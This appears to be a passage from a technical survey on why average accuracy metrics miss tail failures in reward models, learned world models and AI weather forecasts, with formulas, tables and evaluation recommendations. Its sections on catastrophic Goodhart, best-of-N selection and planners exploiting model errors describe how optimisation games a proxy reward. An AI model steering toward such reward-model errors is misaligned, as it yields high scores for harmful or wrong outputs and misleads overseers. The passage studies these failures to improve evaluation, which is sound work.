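Whether Q falls at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose that each score is the answer's true quality plus an error that is independent of quality, and that quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. To reach a score of s, a correct answer needs an error of s − 1 and an incorrect one needs an error of s. If p is the probability density of the errors, Bayes' rule gives

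odds of correct at score s = prior odds · p(s − 1)/p(s).

The table shows the result when half of all answers are correct. The Gaussian errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors have a scale of 1 and exponential tails, and the Student t errors have 3 degrees of freedom and power-law tails.

| Errors | Chance correct at score 3 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |
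| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student t | 75% | 60% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, the ratio of densities is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit, so a higher score is always stronger evidence that an answer is correct. With Laplace errors, the ratio stays at e once the score is above 1. With power-law errors, the ratio approaches 1 because an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 99, so a very high score gives almost no information about quality.

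Gui and colleagues prove that, for any bounded measure of quality, the effect of best-of-N selection as N grows depends on how the errors are distributed. With Gaussian errors, average quality keeps rising towards the highest possible value. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the average for a random answer, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to that average. If selection helped at some smaller N in the heavy-tailed case, there is a finite best N, and generating more candidates than that lowers average quality.

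They checked this in simulations with up to 512 candidates. With Student t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates. According to the theory, it must eventually return to the average, but too slowly for the simulation to show the decline.

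#### Tails that stay invisible

No experiment with a limited number of candidates can rule out a later decline. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of answers. The selected answer comes from that share with probability

1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ,

so the two expected qualities differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible quality. The top share is therefore nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ. If a reward model goes badly wrong on its top 1 in 10,000 answers, selection from 64 candidates picks one of them 0.6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 candidates, it does so 63 per cent of the time.

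Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of answers can show that quality keeps rising once the number of candidates exceeds the size of the pool. Their argument uses a small heavy-tailed component, much like the mixtures that defeat proper scoring rules. But the developer chooses how many candidates to draw, and one who never draws more than 64 doesn't need to know what would happen at 10,000.

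### When incorrect answers have more variable scores

Gaussian errors are reassuring only if their spread does not depend on quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if it does, selection converges on the quality level with the widest spread of errors, which may be the worst one. In one of their simulations with such errors, selection failed even though the reward model's ranking accuracy was 0.828.

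Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The largest of n such scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If incorrect answers have the lower mean but the larger spread, their maximum catches up when

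μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n),

which gives

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, suppose correct answers score 2 points higher than incorrect ones on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one with probability Φ(2/√(1 + 1.5²)), or about 87 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The crossover scale is e⁸, or about 3,000 candidates.

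Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order scale and not as the exact best N, and in this example the two are far apart. If half of all answers are correct, integrating the two distributions numerically gives these results:

| Candidates (N) | Selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 25 | 87% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 72% |
| 60,000 | 47% |

The best N is about 25. A higher score is good evidence only up to 3.6 (with the mean for incorrect answers set at zero), and about 3 per cent of answers score above that. Beyond N = 25, performance declines slowly at first, so a developer who tested up to N = 64 would see a loss of less than one percentage point and might attribute it to chance. Selection becomes worse than a random choice only beyond roughly 45,000 candidates.

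A second reward model could have the same pairwise accuracy of 87 per cent, with equal spreads of 1 and a gap in means of 1.57. With 3,000 candidates, it would pick a wrong answer well under 1 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the first model, a difference that pairwise accuracy cannot detect.

To see which pattern real reward models follow, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination eventually makes selection harmful, and in some settings accuracy did rise and then fall.

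They also propose a way to decide when to stop adding candidates without knowing which answers are correct. The method fits two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops when the number of candidates reaches the estimated n*. With a reward model prone to this failure, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where more candidates did harm. The rule depends on correct answers having the higher average score, which was false for about 11 per cent of the problem instances they checked.

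### Training and catastrophic Goodhart

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to obtain high scores from a reward model. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version before this training. If U is the reward model's score, the objective is

E[U] − β · KL(trained‖base),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a trained model close to the base model will write answers of the kind on which the reward model is reliable.

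Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty cannot guarantee this when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. If the scores of the base model's answers have a finite mean and a heavy tail (one that falls more slowly than any exponential), then for any target M and any ε above zero, there is a trained model with a mean score above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

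To prove it, choose a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down all other answers slightly to compensate. The boosted answers each score more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the base model's probability of a score above t. Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. The gain of c remains, and c can be as large as one likes.

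Suppose the base model's scores have a mean of 1 and exceed t with probability 1/(1 + t)², the same power law as the long power cuts in the hospital example. About one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. If training raises that share to one in 1,000, the mean score rises from 1 to about 21, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.0105 nats. If training instead raises the share of scores above a million to one in 100,000, the mean is again about 21 and the divergence is 0.00015 nats. If the base model's scores had an exponential tail with the same mean of 1, no trained model within 0.0105 nats of it could have a mean above about 1.15.

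The trained model in the first case would be hard to tell from the base model in ordinary use, since 999 of every 1,000 answers come from the same distribution as before. Training has made the remaining kind of answer 100,000 times as common, whereas best-of-64 selection could make it at most 64 times as common. This barely raises the KL divergence, which is an average in which rare answers count for little. A misjudged disaster barely changes a held-out score for the same reason.

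The theorem does not establish whether the high-scoring answers are good. But if true quality has a light tail under the base model, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in average quality, so almost all the gain in score must come from the reward model's errors.

#### Whether training would find such a model

The theorem shows that these trained models exist, not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would increase both the score and the KL divergence, in which case true quality might still improve. They point out that a bounded reward rules out the problem. However, bounding the reward creates another problem when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both exceed the clipping limit.

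Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a further reason to doubt that training would find rare errors quickly. They study policy gradient training, the usual method in RLHF, which raises the probability of answers that score above the current average. In their simplified setting, an answer influences training in proportion to its current probability. If rewards are bounded and the reward model is wrong only about answers that the initial language model almost never gives, training on it for a limited time produces nearly the same language model as training on the true reward.

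Longer training requires the errors to be much rarer. In one example, rewards lie between −1 and 1, errors are as large as that range allows, and answers are represented by vectors of length at most 1. Guaranteeing that the two trained models differ by at most one percentage point in the probability of any event then requires the misjudged answers to start with a total probability below about 1 in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 49 billion for two. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short training runs.

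#### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues also have reassuring results. If error and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then average true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This theorem requires independence, unlike the one about heavy tails.

Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model makes no error on answers with quality below −1 or above 1, and makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on the rest. Quality and error both have light tails, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the answers with very high scores have quality between −1 and 1 and large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises average quality above 1.

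Real errors probably depend on quality. In experiments from 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Independent, light-tailed errors would not produce that result, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence explains it.

They then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail but the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one.

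Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by only about 0.02. The gains in the theorem require far less divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

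### What ranking accuracy predicts

Despite these problems, average metrics have predicted reward models' performance in best-of-N selection well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. They tested 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each to choose among 16 candidate answers in seven other evaluations. The correlation between benchmark score and the average quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

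This is strong evidence that a single accuracy figure can identify the better reward models at N = 16. At that N, the top 1 per cent of answers has 15 per cent of the selection weight, so a flaw there would do some damage, but a flaw in the top 0.01 per cent would have almost no visible effect. A developer also cannot tell from a correlation across models whether a particular model has a peak, or where.

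The benchmark was less informative about training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, using 17 different reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor language models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model were built from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Other benchmarks had the same weakness.

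#### Accuracy without separation

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice. Training also depends on the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy does not measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this using reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the language model's own answers to a prompt.

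If the variance of a reward model's scores is low, all likely answers get nearly the same score, so training changes the model slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can have arbitrarily low variance, so training with it can be slower than training with a much less accurate one.

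They tested this by training a language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as a proxy for the true reward. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The five others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own answers. The language model improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

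Those correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to train with. The result also concerns learning speed rather than safety. In longer runs with the less accurate reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance helps a language model learn faster from the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

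#### Counting only harmful errors

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy metric by ignoring errors that should not affect training. Policy gradient training generally lowers the probability of answers that score below the language model's current average, so misranking those answers against each other does little harm. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. If the language model gives that answer often and an excellent one rarely, accurate rewards can make it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time.

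Their harm-aware accuracy therefore does not count a misranking as an error if every rejected answer in the comparison scores below the average for the language model's own answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the metrics with the gain in true reward, again measured by another reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it would be a poor basis for a safety claim. It is also still an average over a fixed set of comparisons, so a reward model could do well on it while giving its highest scores to rare, harmful answers.

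### Tail failures in real reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for failures among the highest-ranked answers with a statistic they call tail excess, which is the average true quality of those answers minus the average true quality of all answers. A negative value means that the reward model's top-ranked answers are worse on average than randomly chosen ones. Calculating tail excess requires knowing which answers are correct.

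They applied it to public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. Only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task had negative tail excess in the top eighth of answers, all in code generation. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed the rise and fall that the theory describes. Its selections were best at N = 2, and by N = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. Selection with three others did harm from the start, with losses of 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

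Starling-7B appears to be the same reward model that Kwa and colleagues found to have roughly normal scores. The two findings are compatible because a light tail helps only if the errors are independent of quality. Here, incorrect programs made up most of the high-scoring programs, and a larger share of them than of all programs.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether tail excess could guide a limit on N. They split the data for each combination in two, using one half to choose a limit and the other to check whether it helped. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them in code generation. Tail excess ranked a test where the limit helped above one where it did not 98.3 per cent of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2 per cent of the time, a difference within sampling error. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing which answers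 are correct, did worse than chance at 35.5 per cent.

Ranking accuracy probably did well because most of these failures were easy to detect. If choosing the higher-scoring of two answers gives worse results than choosing at random, the reward model must score the incorrect answer higher in more than half of the pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer. Any test of ranking accuracy on that task would detect this. An average over many tasks might miss it, because a reward model can be bad at judging code but good at judging mathematics.

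Gui and colleagues found a less obvious failure in a controlled experiment. They took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and gave each answer to the reward model Tulu-3 8B in several formats.

| What the reward model received | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Fall in share correct from best N to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) |
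| Masked question and answer | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
| Shuffled question and answer | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 point (not significant) |
| Answer only | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |

The last two rows differ by only three points in ranking accuracy, but their tail excesses have opposite signs and only the last row has a clear decline. The cause is uncertain because removing the question also changed the chat format of the reward model's input.

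The rarity of failures in the public data seems to conflict with Yano and colleagues' finding that incorrect answers often have more variable scores. The number of candidates may explain much of the difference. Gui and colleagues had 32 answers per prompt in the public data, while Yano and colleagues had 10,000. In the Gaussian example above, accuracy peaks at about N = 25, so a pool of 32 would show almost no decline.

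### What an evaluator should report

For best-of-N selection, the most useful result is the true quality of the selected answers at each N up to the one in use, for the same language model and kind of task. The evaluator should also give the pool size and make no claim about larger N. For each task, the evaluator should separately report ranking accuracy, the tail excess, and the number of labelled answers used to estimate the tail excess. If ranking accuracy and the tail excess disagree, the tail excess is the better guide to large N, because most of the selection weight is then in the tail.

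To bound the rate of harm after selection, an evaluator has to test the selected answers. If the evaluator runs best-of-64 on 3,000 independent prompts and finds no harmful answer among those selected, the rule of three bounds the rate of harmful selections at 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This requires 192,000 candidates but only 3,000 human judgements. Finding no harmful answer among 3,000 randomly chosen candidates would bound the harmful share of candidates at 1 in 1,000, but the rate after selection from 64 could still be as high as 6.2 per cent.

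Training has no comparable limit on how much more common an answer can become, so tests of the reward model cannot bound the harm done by the trained language model. The evaluator can report ranking accuracy and reward variance on the language model's own answers, which help to predict whether training will work. During training, people should judge the highest-scoring answers from successive versions of the model, because a small KL divergence does not guarantee that those answers are sound. Any bound on harm must come from tests of the final version, because even a short further round of training can change how often the model gives its rarest answers.

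## World models used for planning and testing

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three main uses for a world model's predictions. A planner can compare actions before the agent takes one, a learning algorithm can train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on simulated experience, and an evaluator can test another system inside the model instead of in the real world.

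Developers usually train a world model on single steps. From recorded states s, actions a and next states s′, they choose the model's parameters to maximise

Σ ln p(s′ | s, a),

which is the same as minimising the log score. If the model outputs a single prediction instead of a distribution, they usually minimise its squared error. To look further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting state, which produces a rollout.

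Errors can grow quickly in a rollout. Suppose a model of a robot arm adds an error of 1 millimetre at each step, and the arm's dynamics multiply any existing error by 1.1. After H steps, the error in millimetres is

(1.1^H − 1)/0.1.

After 50 steps, the error is 1.16 metres. With the same one-step error, it would be 5 centimetres if errors only added up.

### Better predictions without better control

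World models are trained to predict, but their users want good decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared its likelihood on recorded data with the reward a planner earned using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that had better likelihood on data from expert performances, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data spread across all the states the systems could be in.

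They also took a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to the model that would lower the reward without worsening the likelihood. They altered only the last layer, about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model that is bad for control can be very close to a good one and have just as good a likelihood. It does not show that ordinary training often produces such a model.

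The link between accuracy and control is not always weak. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that learning one-step transitions is optimal in theory, because they contain everything a planner needs. But imperfect models may make errors where they affect decisions. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to states near the best known path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance, and the planner did worse when the data came only from states very close to that path.

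World models that generate video have the same problem. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrange the evidence for such models on eight levels. The lowest four concern the video itself, such as whether it looks realistic and obeys physics. The upper four concern decisions: whether the model responds correctly to actions, predicts rewards, ranks policies correctly and helps an agent perform better. A model might generate realistic videos of a robot hand but show the same grasp whatever command the hand receives. On two benchmarks in their survey, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, video quality did not reliably predict practical usefulness.

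### How a planner finds the errors

A planner does to a world model roughly what best-of-N selection does to a reward model:

1. It proposes many sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the outcome and reward of each sequence.
3. The planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Since the prediction is the true reward plus an error, this favours sequences whose rewards the model overestimates.
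4. The agent takes the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state. If the model is still too optimistic about the same route, the planner chooses it again.

A warehouse robot's world model might be exact except that it treats a glass door as open space. One plan in 1,000 goes through the door, and those plans look the fastest. In a test on random plans, the model would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But a planner that compares 5,000 random plans has a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one that goes through the door, and it will choose that plan. With ten plans, the chance is 1 per cent, so a more thorough search makes the robot more likely to crash.

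Average accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is in use. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note that an agent may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, or may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the exploitability gap, which is

reward the model predicts for the optimised policy − reward that policy earns in reality.

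If the model predicts a reward of 100 for going through the door and the robot earns nothing, the gap is about 100, while the model's average error over random plans is 0.1. Their survey of roughly forty works that use world models for control, policy evaluation or robot training data found essentially none that reported this gap. For real robots, they suggest at least running the model's highest-scoring plans and checking whether they succeed. A low gap is reassuring only about the planner used in the test, because a stronger planner might find errors that it missed.

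### A missing rule in an otherwise exact model

Some world models are computer programs written by a language model. The developer accepts a program if it reproduces every step of N sample rollouts to within a small tolerance. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied what happens when the program lacks one rule of the environment. If a random rollout has a probability r of bringing that rule into play, the chance that all N independent rollouts miss it is

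(1 − r)^N.

When the sampled inputs never trigger the rule, the programs with and without it give identical answers on all of them, so no learner can tell from the sample which program is right.

The study used three simulated environments: a cart that can hit a wall, a pendulum with a hard stop, and a point moving in a plane with two circular sticky patches. In each, a large reward lies beyond the obstacle and a smaller one is within reach. The table gives one setting for each environment. The return is the total reward in an episode.

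| Environment | Random rollouts that meet the obstacle | Chance that 40 rollouts all miss it | Return with the true rules | Return without the obstacle in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.14% | 63% | 17.77 | 0.02 |
| Pendulum | 1.96% | 45% | 20.08 | 0.12 |
| Sticky patches | 15.0% | 0.15% | 18.47 | 0 |

With the true rules, the cart's planner goes left to the small reward. Without the wall in its model, it drives right, stops at the wall and keeps replanning the same route until the episode ends. If the program always lacks the wall, the expected loss from using it whenever it passes the test is

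0.63 × (17.77 − 0.02) ≈ 11.2,

or nearly two-thirds of what the planner could have earned. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5 per cent would take 262 rollouts, and reducing it to one in a million would take about 1,205.

The results for missing obstacles were the same at every tolerance from 0.000000001 to 0.3, because the program that omits the wall is exactly right until the cart touches it and badly wrong afterwards. A program that doubled the cart's drag was wrong throughout and failed every test, yet the planner lost nothing by using it. Average error would rank the doubled-drag program as the worse of the two, even though the missing wall is worse for planning.

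The size of the loss depends on the planner. Search with the cross-entropy method led to almost no loss, because it seldom generated routes that crossed the obstacle. The environments are also simple, and their rewards favour routes where the missing rule applies. The results therefore show how bad the failure can be, but not how common it is in practice.

#### Attempts at repair

Aguilar Martín then had two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the programs from descriptions that omitted the obstacle. Across 20 separate samples for the cart, every program written from a sample without a wall contact passed the test but had no wall. When samples included a contact with the wall or the pendulum's stop, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts.

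With two-dimensional regions, they recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts, often replacing the circular patch with a straight boundary. Eight changes to the experiment, including a larger budget and a square patch, did not fix the failure. In one of these variations, a three-line least-squares fit recovered the circle from all 20 samples, while the language model recovered it from none. When told the patch's shape and location, the language model worked out the radius in all 20 attempts. In the main experiments with circular patches, the acceptance test rejected every program whose sample included a patch contact, so the failed repairs did not put a dangerous program into use.

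These programs had passed on the same rollouts that the language model used to write them. Of 650 programs that had passed, 40 failed on a fresh sample of 40 rollouts. For the cart, using both samples lowers the chance that the rollouts miss the wall from 63 to 40 per cent. But a fresh sample can miss errors in the same way as the original. Three pendulum programs with an invented second stop passed on both the fresh sample and a further 100 rollouts, because none of those rollouts reached the invented stop's position.

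A planner can also correct for errors in its model after a collision. When the real cart hits a wall that the model lacks, the planner can mark the place and avoid it in future plans. One contact was enough for the cart and pendulum, though the method failed in 7 of 20 episodes with the sticky patch placed farthest away. Because the method relies on a first contact, it doesn't help if that contact is a fatal crash.

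#### Where the test looks and where the planner looks

An assumption of smoothness could rule out errors confined to a very small region. Suppose that neither the real dynamics nor the model can change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. If they differ by η at some point, their difference can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, so it stays above a tolerance ε out to a distance of

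(η − ε)/(2L).

For the wall error of 4.2, with ε = 0.01 and L = 5.77, that distance is 0.36. A test that samples the area densely enough will find the error. On the cart, however, only 1.9 per cent of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region where the acceptance test could give this guarantee. The wall also breaks the assumption, because the cart's velocity jumps to zero on contact.

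A more useful quantity is the chance that the planner ever queries the model where it is wrong. Aguilar Martín proves that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss from using the model cannot exceed this chance. Until the planner makes such a query, it gets the same answers as from the true rules, so it chooses the same actions. The planner that ignored the wall hit it in every episode, while random rollouts hit it in 1.14 per cent. A test that samples the planner's own queries would have found the error at once. In the real world, though, checking those queries could mean trying the dangerous actions.

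### Learned weather models on extremes

AI weather models are learned simulators with an unusually good public record, because their forecasts can be checked against observed weather every day, though they do not choose actions. Their performance on extremes has been disputed. As described earlier, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the physics-based model HRES did better on record-breaking events, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that newer probabilistic AI models did better on heat and cold.

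*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of score can produce such conflicts. It compares HRES with three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, on the same 2022 forecasts over land. By average error, HRES was slightly better at a lead time of one day, and Aurora had the best temperature forecasts at longer lead times. The table gives the results for HRES and Aurora on records, with lead times from one to ten days combined.

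| Record | Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For every 1,000 heat records, HRES missed 469 and gave 990 false alarms, while Aurora missed 732 and gave 112. If a city based its heat warnings only on these forecasts, it should prefer HRES when a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora otherwise. The average temperature error does not show this trade-off.

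Aurora's forecasts are cautious partly because of how it was trained. A model trained to minimise squared or absolute error learns to forecast the centre of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30 per cent chance of 42 degrees and a 70 per cent chance of 36, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.8. If the existing record is 40, that forecast will miss every new record, even though the probabilities behind it are exactly right.

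When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on days when a record fell, HRES generally came first. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, because false alarms cost nothing. They also used a weighted squared error that counts every day:

(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊.

Here x is the forecast, y the outcome and t the record, and the subscript + means that negative values become zero. With a record of 40, a miss (forecasting 39 when the outcome is 41) gets a penalty of 1, while a false alarm (forecasting 41 when the outcome is 39) gets a penalty of 3. HRES did worst on this score at longer lead times because of its false alarms. Neither result shows which model is better for a user who fears misses more than false alarms.

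The models differed much less in how informative their forecasts were. Biegert and colleagues found that most of the gap came from miscalibration, which a forecaster can partly correct. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* found that, after such a correction, AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed as the thresholds rose.

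#### Where the average was a good guide

Probabilistic models avoid the problem of forecasting only a central value. Wessel and colleagues checked tail calibration and also scored two of these models against the leading physics-based ensemble. The first two columns show the improvement over the raw ensemble at a lead time of three days, and the last column covers lead times of up to five days.

| Forecast | Average score (CRPS) | Chance of record heat (Brier score) | Records hotter than every run |
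|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 25% better | 24% better | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% better | 21% better | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% better | 14% better | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | – | – | 39–45% |

Here the forecasts ranked in the same order on the average score as on the score for record heat, so someone who chose WeatherNext2 for its average would also have had the best forecasts of records. This is strong evidence for using averages to choose between weather models for heat, although WeatherGen's advantage on records varied by region and fell to 1 or 2 per cent in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes.

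The extremes are also harder to measure. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contained about 796,000 and 623,000 heat records, but only 317,000 in common. When Wessel and colleagues switched from one reconstruction to the other, the AI models lost much of their advantage on records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7 to 19 per cent on the Brier score.

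Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues found underestimated peak winds, and *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found a weakness in track forecasts when it tested Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. An emergency planner who relied on the average track error would have chosen the weaker model for those storms.

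### Reporting by hazard, horizon and severity

Wang and colleagues argue that low average one-step error cannot establish safety, and that a model that is well calibrated overall may be poorly calibrated in rare, dangerous situations. They want developers to check a model's uncertainty in the conditions where a planner will depend on it, and to measure how errors change with rollout length. Severity also matters, because they distinguish average cost from rare catastrophe. A developer who followed this advice would report results separately for each hazard, horizon and level of severity.

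A model can be perfectly calibrated over one step and badly calibrated over many. Suppose a delivery robot's position error at each step has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the model draws an independent error at each step. After 100 steps, its predicted standard deviation is 10 centimetres. But if the real error comes from the friction of that day's floor, it is the same at every step, and the true standard deviation is 100 centimetres. The model's 95 per cent intervals contain the true position 95 per cent of the time after one step, but only about 16 per cent of the time after 100.

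Average cost can stay within its limit while a catastrophe remains possible. To assess severity, the developer can apply the occurrence check for tail calibration at several cost levels.

#### Choosing the dangerous cases

Reporting separately on hazardous states can bring back the forecaster's dilemma if the developer defines those states by what happened. For example, a driving model might correctly predict a 10 per cent chance of a skid on each of 1,000 wet approaches to a junction and a 1 per cent chance on each of 9,000 dry ones. There should be about 100 skids on the wet approaches and 90 on the dry ones. If the developer tests the model only on those 190 skids, its average predicted chance of a skid is 5.7 per cent, so it looks far too optimistic even though its predictions were correct.

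Grouping cases by the forecast avoids this but can miss a hazard to which the model assigns a low risk. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 dry approaches were actually icy, with a 30 per cent chance of a skid, and the model predicted 1 per cent for them too. The observed rate in the whole group would be 1.3 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for chance or a small error.

The developer would see the problem by grouping approaches by conditions known beforehand. Across all approaches with a road temperature below freezing, whatever happened next, the predicted rate is 1 per cent and the observed rate is 30 per cent. Wessel and colleagues follow a similar principle by fixing their record thresholds from 1979–2017 data and scoring every forecast, whether or not a record was broken.

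Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a model's uncertainty just before a safety violation with its uncertainty in harmless but unfamiliar states. Looking only at the moments before violations would give a good score to a model that was always uncertain. They reduce this risk by also asking for the share of plans that the system rejects or shortens. A fairer test would select cases by a condition such as "a pedestrian within 5 metres", including those where nothing went wrong.

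Separate reporting also requires more data. Five hazards, four horizons and three levels of severity give 60 results. Each result needs about 7,100 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence overall, that all 60 failure rates are below 1 in 1,000. A single result would need 3,000. If the same runs serve for every horizon and severity, the total is about 35,000, and each hazard must occur in all 7,100 of its runs.

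### Certifying another system inside a simulator

When a developer uses a world model to test another system, any hazard missing from the model is also missing from the tests. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical storms repeatedly forecast Category 5 storms as weaker than they were. An engineer who used it to generate storms for testing a sea wall might never see the wall fail.

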